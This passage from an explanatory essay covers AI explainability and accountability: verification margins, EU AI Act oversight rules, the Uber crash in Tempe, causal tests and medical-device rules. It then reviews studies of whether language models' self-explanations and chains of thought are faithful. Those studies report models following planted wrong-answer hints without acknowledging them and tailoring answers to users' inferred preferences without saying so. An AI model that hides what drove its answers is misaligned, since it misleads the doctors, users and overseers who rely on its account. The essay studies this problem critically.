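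The nearest failure is therefore more than 1.5 away and no more than 4 away. The simple method's bound is too low because it takes both parts of the formula at their lowest. The first is lowest when b falls and the second when b rises, and b can't do both at once. A better proof uses the fact that max(0, x) is never less than x, so the score is never less than (a + b − 10) + (a − b), which equals 2a − 10. As long as a is at least 7, the score is at least 4, so every change of up to 3 is safe. The true margin is 3, because just beyond that, at a = 6.9 and b = 6, the score is 2.9 + 0.9 = 3.8 and the car doesn't brake.

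If each sensor can be wrong by up to 2, the better proof shows that the car will still brake, while the simple method can't show whether it will. If the sensors can be wrong by 3.5, the car is unsafe, and an engineer who treated the search result of 4 as a safe margin would not know it.

Real networks are much harder to verify than this formula. Finding the exact distance is NP-hard for common neural networks, so engineers often have to accept a lower bound well below the true distance. A proof also covers only changes that have been described numerically, so proving that a decision survives small sensor errors doesn't show that it survives fog. The proof doesn't show that the decision is correct either, because a car could reliably fail to brake for a person it has mistaken for a shadow.

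### Supervising a system in use

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets out part of what people need to supervise a high-risk system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

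Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The EU has postponed both articles until at least December 2027.

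Neither article requires an explanation of every output, but a person can't interpret an output correctly without knowing what it means, and this can be surprisingly unclear. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) calls the clear and unambiguous use of terms *semantic transparency*. Its example is acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. It cites a review of models for predicting the condition that found 44 different definitions. Most of the models claimed to follow the same international standard, but most versions of it left out how much urine the patient produces, the standard's most powerful predictor.

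Even a model that includes urine output can apply the standard in several ways. Pierce and colleagues mention a limit of 6 millilitres per kilogram over 12 hours, which averages 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Suppose a patient who weighs 80 kilograms produces 30 millilitres an hour for 11 hours and 60 millilitres in the other hour, for a total of 390 millilitres.

- If the model uses the 12-hour total and the patient's real weight, the limit is 480 and the patient has the condition.
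- If every single hour must be below the limit of 40, the hour with 60 means that the patient doesn't have it.
- If the model uses the 12-hour total and an "ideal" weight of 60 kilograms, the limit falls to 360 and the patient doesn't have it.

A doctor who sees only "high risk of acute kidney injury" doesn't know which of these conditions the model is predicting, and a heat map or a list of important features would not show which. The doctor needs the model's definition of acute kidney injury, which the provider can put in the instructions before anyone uses the system.

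Explanations that accompany individual outputs also take time to read. A doctor planning tomorrow's treatment may have that time, but the driver of an automated car often doesn't.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

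Uber gave NTSB investigators the data the car had recorded and a playback of what its sensors had detected. The investigators used these to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
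| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The car detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It then could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even for pedestrians, it assumed a destination only if they were near a crosswalk.

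With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show until about one second before the impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

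The important explanations concern engineers' decisions, made long before the crash, to discard the tracking history, delay braking and rely on one operator. A heat map showing why the software labelled the woman as a bicycle would have added little to this account. McDermid and colleagues argue that technical explanations can describe what a model did but can't justify it, and that the system's developers have to provide the justification. They mention that developers of automated vehicles may accept more false alarms to miss fewer pedestrians. Uber made the opposite trade-off when it delayed braking by one second, and it relied on the operator to compensate.

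Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even if braking can't prevent a collision.

### Changing an input and replaying the scene

Investigators can ask "what if?" about a crash in two ways. They can change a model's input and see whether its output changes, as in a counterfactual explanation, or they can change something about the scene and work out everything that would have followed. The playback Uber provided did neither, because it showed only what actually happened.

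To test a changed input, investigators need the exact sensor data the model received, the same version of the model with the same settings, and any information it had stored from earlier moments. They could then alter the data recorded 2.6 seconds before the impact so that the software classified the woman as a pedestrian. But this might not have changed the predicted path, because the software would still have discarded her earlier movements. According to the NTSB, the software might have predicted that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continually classified them as a pedestrian. An investigator who changed the data for only one moment could wrongly conclude that the classification didn't matter.

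Replaying the scene also requires a simulation of the sensors, the brakes, the road surface and the other people, because each change affects where the car is and what its sensors detect next. Investigators have to make assumptions about the other people's behavior, such as whether the woman would have kept walking at the same speed.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph when the software recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached that point at roughly 17 mph instead of 39, and about 0.4 seconds later, giving the woman slightly longer to get out of the way. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit still in place, the car would have reached her at about 35 mph. The effect of braking at once therefore depends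 on which parts of the design are changed, so investigators must specify them.

Records can also help answer simpler questions, such as whether a driver overrode the software. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes an accident in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. An explanation of the software's outputs could not have established this without a record of his pedal use.

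Medical investigators need similar records. According to *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, international guidance on AI for diagnostic images advises developers to keep each stage of development traceable, while EU rules require traceability throughout a system's life. Only the EU requirement clearly extends to what a system did after a hospital began using it.

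### When two faults are each enough

Lawyers and investigators often identify causes with the *but-for* test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the Tempe crash, many things probably pass this test. An attentive operator could have braked, and software that kept the tracking history might have predicted the woman's path in time. The test doesn't rank these causes. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona and national bodies that could prevent similar crashes.

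The but-for test fails when two faults are each sufficient to cause the harm. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian at the same moment as its brakes fail. The car would still have hit the pedestrian if only the detector had worked, because it couldn't brake, or if only the brakes had worked, because it hadn't detected anyone. Neither fault passes the test, so neither seems to have caused the crash.

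The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting investigators change other facts before applying it. Let D be 1 if the detector fails and B be 1 if the brakes fail. The crash, C, happens if either does:

C = 1 if D = 1 or B = 1

To test whether the detector's failure caused the crash, suppose that the brakes had worked, so B = 0. The crash then depends on the detector, because C is 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0. The detector's failure therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the brakes' failure.

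Halpern and Pearl's definition limits which facts investigators can change when testing for a cause, because otherwise almost anything could count as one. The suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. With the suspected cause in place, the outcome must still occur when investigators make any or all of the other changes. The suspected cause must also contain nothing unnecessary, so "the detector failed and the radio was on" doesn't qualify.

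Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which investigators may hold other facts as they actually were but can't change them. Under this version, the two faults together are a cause, and each is a part of it but not a cause by itself. Under either version, engineers learn that they have to repair both faults. The simple but-for test could have led them to repair neither, since neither repair alone would have prevented the crash.

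### What European rules for diagnostic tests require

In medicine, explanations can be part of the safety argument for market approval. The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue, including software that analyses images of tissue for diagnosis. Manufacturers must provide evidence of scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. Plass and colleagues argue that explainability and causability help with all three.

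*Scientific validity* means a proven link between the software's output and the patient's condition. Plass and colleagues give the example of software that measures Ki-67, a marker of how fast tumour cells are dividing. The software reports the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that a stain marks as positive. Earlier studies have established that this percentage is medically useful, so the manufacturer only has to show that the software really measures it. The manufacturer can do this by having the software mark every nucleus it counted and show which ones it classed as positive.

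Suppose a network marks 200 tumour nuclei, classifies 40 of them as positive, and reports 20%. A pathologist checks the marks and sees that 10 of the positive nuclei don't belong to tumour cells. The correct result is 30 out of 190, or about 16%. The pathologist can make this correction without knowing anything about the network.

Their other example is software that predicts how long patients with colorectal cancer will survive. Its developers didn't specify which features it should look for. When experts examined its results, they found that small groups of tumour cells near fat cells were associated with high risk. Because nobody had yet validated this feature, Plass and colleagues want independent studies of whether it is linked to survival in other patients.

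They also write that a manufacturer can't demonstrate a link between a black box's output and the condition. This claim seems too strong. The studies they recommend would compare a tissue feature with survival, and researchers could compare the software's predictions with survival in the same way, without knowing how it made them. The explanation is still valuable because it gave researchers a specific biological idea to test.

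*Analytical performance* means that the software gives accurate results across all the samples it is meant for, including different stains, scanners and image qualities. Explanations can help find why it fails on some samples, but the manufacturer also has to describe the training data, since users can't tell from a heat map that a type of patient was missing from that data.

*Clinical performance* concerns what happens when medical staff use the software. Causability matters most here because the study includes the person who receives the explanation. Plass and colleagues want an interface that lets pathologists ask "what if?" questions without slowing them down. They don't test whether it improves diagnoses, which a manufacturer would still have to show.

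Safety engineers give explanations a similarly limited role. In one example, they built a safety argument for a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator, and used explanations as some of the evidence. The explanations could show, for instance, that the advice depended on measurements doctors consider relevant, but not that patients would be safe if doctors followed it. The engineers concluded that explanations were valuable for assurance but not sufficient.

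### Would more testing protect patients better?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, argues that medicine should rely less on explanations. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a network, but not whether the network found a sign of disease there or something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume it found a sign of disease. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, both on the developers' own data and at other hospitals, and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use.

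Medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Pierce and colleagues report the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors often learn what works before they learn why. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C, and doctors prescribed aspirin without knowing exactly how it worked. On this view, a trial showing that patients do better is a stronger reason to use an AI system than an explanation of how it reaches its outputs.

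Pierce and colleagues, drawing on work by Véliz and others, note a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they receive new data. A trial of last year's version may not apply to this year's. Hospitals' scanners and patients also change, so validation has to continue after release.

As a compromise, Pierce and colleagues suggest that accuracy is usually a good enough reason for a doctor to act on a recommendation for today's patient. They think causal explanations matter mainly for future patients, because such explanations help researchers improve medical knowledge. This division is sensible, but the asthma example shows an important exception. The model was accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients aggressively, but would have become dangerous if they had used it to change that treatment. Reading the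 model's rule beforehand was safer than running a trial, which could have revealed the danger only by exposing patients to it.

The sceptics have a stronger case about explanations used in patient care. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* warned in 2020 that the benefits still needed to be proven in practice, and recent evidence has not removed that doubt. In the 2025 skin-cancer study, experts who didn't adjust the model's concepts seemed to trust the model too much, and in the 2026 study of language models, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. Neither study measured harm to patients, but both suggest that explanations can increase automation bias, which people are meant to guard against under Article 14.

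Rudin responds to the weakness of post hoc explanations by proposing interpretable models instead. Durán and Jongsma, whose work Pierce and colleagues discuss, argue that if a second algorithm explains the first, people have to trust the second too, and it may be just as opaque. With an interpretable model, the safety case doesn't need a separate argument that the explanation is faithful.

The asthma example supports Rudin, since a readable rule exposed the danger. But that rule came from a table of patient records, and according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, models that clinicians can follow directly usually perform worse on complex images.

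Some systems fall between a fully interpretable model and a black box. In the Ki-67 software, a network that nobody can interpret finds the nuclei, but the result is a simple percentage, and the pathologist can inspect everything that went into that percentage. This works because pathologists already know what to count. It wouldn't have worked at first for the survival software, which relied on a feature that nobody had thought to look for.

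## Can a language model's account of itself serve as an explanation?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that generates text. It can give an answer and then, if asked, a paragraph of reasons for it. This *self-explanation* differs from the post hoc explanations discussed so far because the system produces it about itself. LIME runs a model on altered inputs, and MYCIN printed a record of the rules it had tried. A language model normally generates more text instead, word by word, just as it generated the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text describes how the model reached the answer.

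Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is more plausibly part of the process that produces the answer than an explanation written afterwards, since each new word depends on the words before it. But the model can also use information that it never writes down.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model. The model reads that an applicant earns 40 and owes 5, refuses the loan, and explains that the debt is too high. This explanation is plausible, since a loan officer might have written it, but it may not be faithful to how the model decided. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such explanations are faithful and argues that existing tests don't suit them. Nobody can look up the true reason in the network's weights, so researchers usually check the explanation against the model's behavior.

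### Does the model's own counterfactual work?

Researchers can test a language model's account of itself by asking for a counterfactual explanation. They first get a decision, then ask the model to change the input so that it would have decided differently. They submit the altered input in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the result. If the bank's model gives a debt of 3 as the change that would have led to approval, the bank can submit the same application with that debt and check whether the model approves it.

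*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes this approach as attractive because counterfactuals suit rules on the right to explanation and the model supplies them without a computationally intensive search. The bank would still want to know whether the counterfactuals are true and whether a smaller change would have been enough to change the decision.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers chose prediction tasks with few enough possible inputs to try them all, so they knew the closest input that would reverse each decision. One task, predicting from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000, had only 1,920 possible inputs.

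When language models were simply asked for a counterfactual, they nearly always gave one that changed their answer, but the change to the input was much larger than necessary. Asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals made the smallest change that would have worked.

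When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. In the loan example, an answer given without that request would be "if you earned 500 and owed nothing", which is true but useless. An answer given with it would be "if you owed 4", and an applicant who acted on that could be refused again.

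When given four inputs to choose from, o3 always picked the closest, so measuring distance wasn't the models' main difficulty. The researchers read 30 of one DeepSeek model's chains of thought and found no attempt to predict its own decisions. Telling it to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Larger models may explain their own decisions better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models would classify them differently. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points. When prompted to identify the key evidence first, the models made smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people had marked. These edits worked less often,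 so the explanations looked better without being more faithful.

### Can someone predict the model from its explanation?

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*, and test it in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which may be a person or another model, sees the question and answer and predicts the model's answer to a similar question.
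3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The researchers put the second question to the original model and compare its answer with both predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

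If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. The explanations from all 18 improved the predictions, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%.

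Explanations from other models helped almost as much, though. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed even smaller differences. They treat the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. If they are right, that knowledge accounts for only a small part of the gain, and the rest came from information that another capable model could supply.

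Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle can't explain both choices.

These predictors were all models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave a similar task to people as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

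The benefit may be limited to orderly questions like these. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to ordinary users' requests, then edited the requests to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

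For behaviour of this kind, explanations from two Qwen models helped predictors no more than reading the conversation did. Training the models on the results of such investigations made their explanations more specific, but many were wrong, and they misled the strongest predictors. The more encouraging study used tables that resemble a loan application, whereas a safety engineer is more likely to be investigating an unexpected mistake.

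### Does the reasoning mention a planted hint?

The third test uses a cause that researchers know in advance. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended heavily on the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which changed the order of the options instead of adding text.

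| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

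According to Young, a 2025 test by Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% with different cues. Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on how the cases are judged, and a second method raised Young's overall rate from 70% to 83%, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is.

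A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the information, but that wording seems too strong because the models were instructed to choose an answer but not asked to explain what had influenced it.

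Hints in a user's message are also easier to detect than many real influences. A bank's model, for example, would probably retrieve an applicant's records with a software tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 were less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the information came from a tool than if it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the models. They were also less likely to record the decision if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary.

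*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In a simple example from Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts, although the show was just as famous.

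### Changing the signals inside the network

All three tests change a model's input. Researchers can also intervene on its *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. In *activation patching*, they record some activations during one run and insert them into another. In *steering*, they strengthen or weaken a pattern of activations. Either method gives a counterfactual about the mechanism, namely that if this internal signal had been different, the output would have been different.

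Suppose the bank's engineers find the activations that represent the applicant's debt. They replace them with activations from an otherwise identical applicant who owes nothing, and change nothing else. If the model now approves the loan, this supports its claim that debt was the reason. If it still refuses, the claim is in doubt, but the engineers can't reject it yet. The network may carry the debt figure in several places, or the replacement may have created a combination of signals that no real application would produce.

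A model's activations can suggest that it reached an answer differently from how its response implies. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that used a calculator, received a wrong result and reported the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. A tool that translates activations into words suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. This is evidence that the answer was present early, but not that it caused the model to report the right result. Researchers could test whether it did by replacing the activations that hold the early answer with those from a different sum and checking whether the reported result changes.

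In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, none of three tools for reading activations helped a predictor judge which edits to a request would change the model's behaviour. This may be because detecting a feature does not show that it causes the behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers did not allow interventions, because changing the activations would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

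### A letter from a lender

What a language model can contribute to a legal explanation depends on whether it made the decision. If the bank keeps its formula and uses a language model only to write the letters, the true reasons exist outside the model and the bank can check each letter against them, though a correct letter can still be unhelpful.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models on refusals made by fixed rules, including US rules on public housing. One invented family had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation from a small Gemma model mentioned only the assets. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

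Arunkumar V counted an explanation as successful if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the decision. Five recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. When four or more independent reasons applied, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not identify the explanations that would fail, because an explanation can give a true reason and omit others. The better remedies were to ask for every rule behind the refusal or to compute the reasons first and give them to the model. With the full list of reasons, three small models averaged 95%.

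If the language model itself makes the decision, the bank has no such list. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and a paragraph the model generates afterwards is not evidence of either. But the bank can test the claims in that paragraph. If the paragraph gives the debt as the reason, the bank can resubmit the application with a debt of 0, several times if the model's answers vary, and report what happened. The bank would then be basing the sentence in its letter on its own test instead of the model's account of itself.

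A tested explanation still wouldn't justify a bad model. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), three small language models predicted loan repayment with scores between 0.59 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An applicant refused by such a model has good grounds for complaint even if the model's explanation is completely faithful.

### Advice in a clinic

Clinics face a further problem because doctors may use a model's explanation to decide whether to trust its advice. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two models almost never mentioned it. If a doctor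 included a mistaken suspicion in a question, a model could therefore repeat it as an apparently independent diagnosis.

They also removed, one at a time, the facts that the models had cited as reasons. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. This evidence is weaker than that from the hint test, because the answer might stay the same even if the model had used the removed fact. For example, one question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The other symptoms might be enough to identify the disease without the silver hair, just as repairing one of two faults might not prevent a crash.

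Patients are unlikely to notice the difference between good and bad explanations. In a separate test with questions from a public medical forum, five doctors rated ChatGPT's answers highest on most measures, including accuracy, but ten lay people rated all three models about equally well. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that accuracy and consistency are also misleading indicators of faithfulness in clinical advice.

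A chain of thought is more useful for a safety case when it reveals a problem than when it reveals none. If the reasoning about an X-ray report relies on the name of the hospital, engineers have a specific shortcut to investigate. If it mentions only signs of disease, the hospital's name may still have affected the answer, and engineers have to change the name and rerun the model to find out. Predictive tests like those of Mayne and colleagues can't show whether this happened in a particular case, because they measure how much explanations help on average. The clinic also needs to know about the rare patient for whom the model gives a dangerous recommendation with a convincing explanation.
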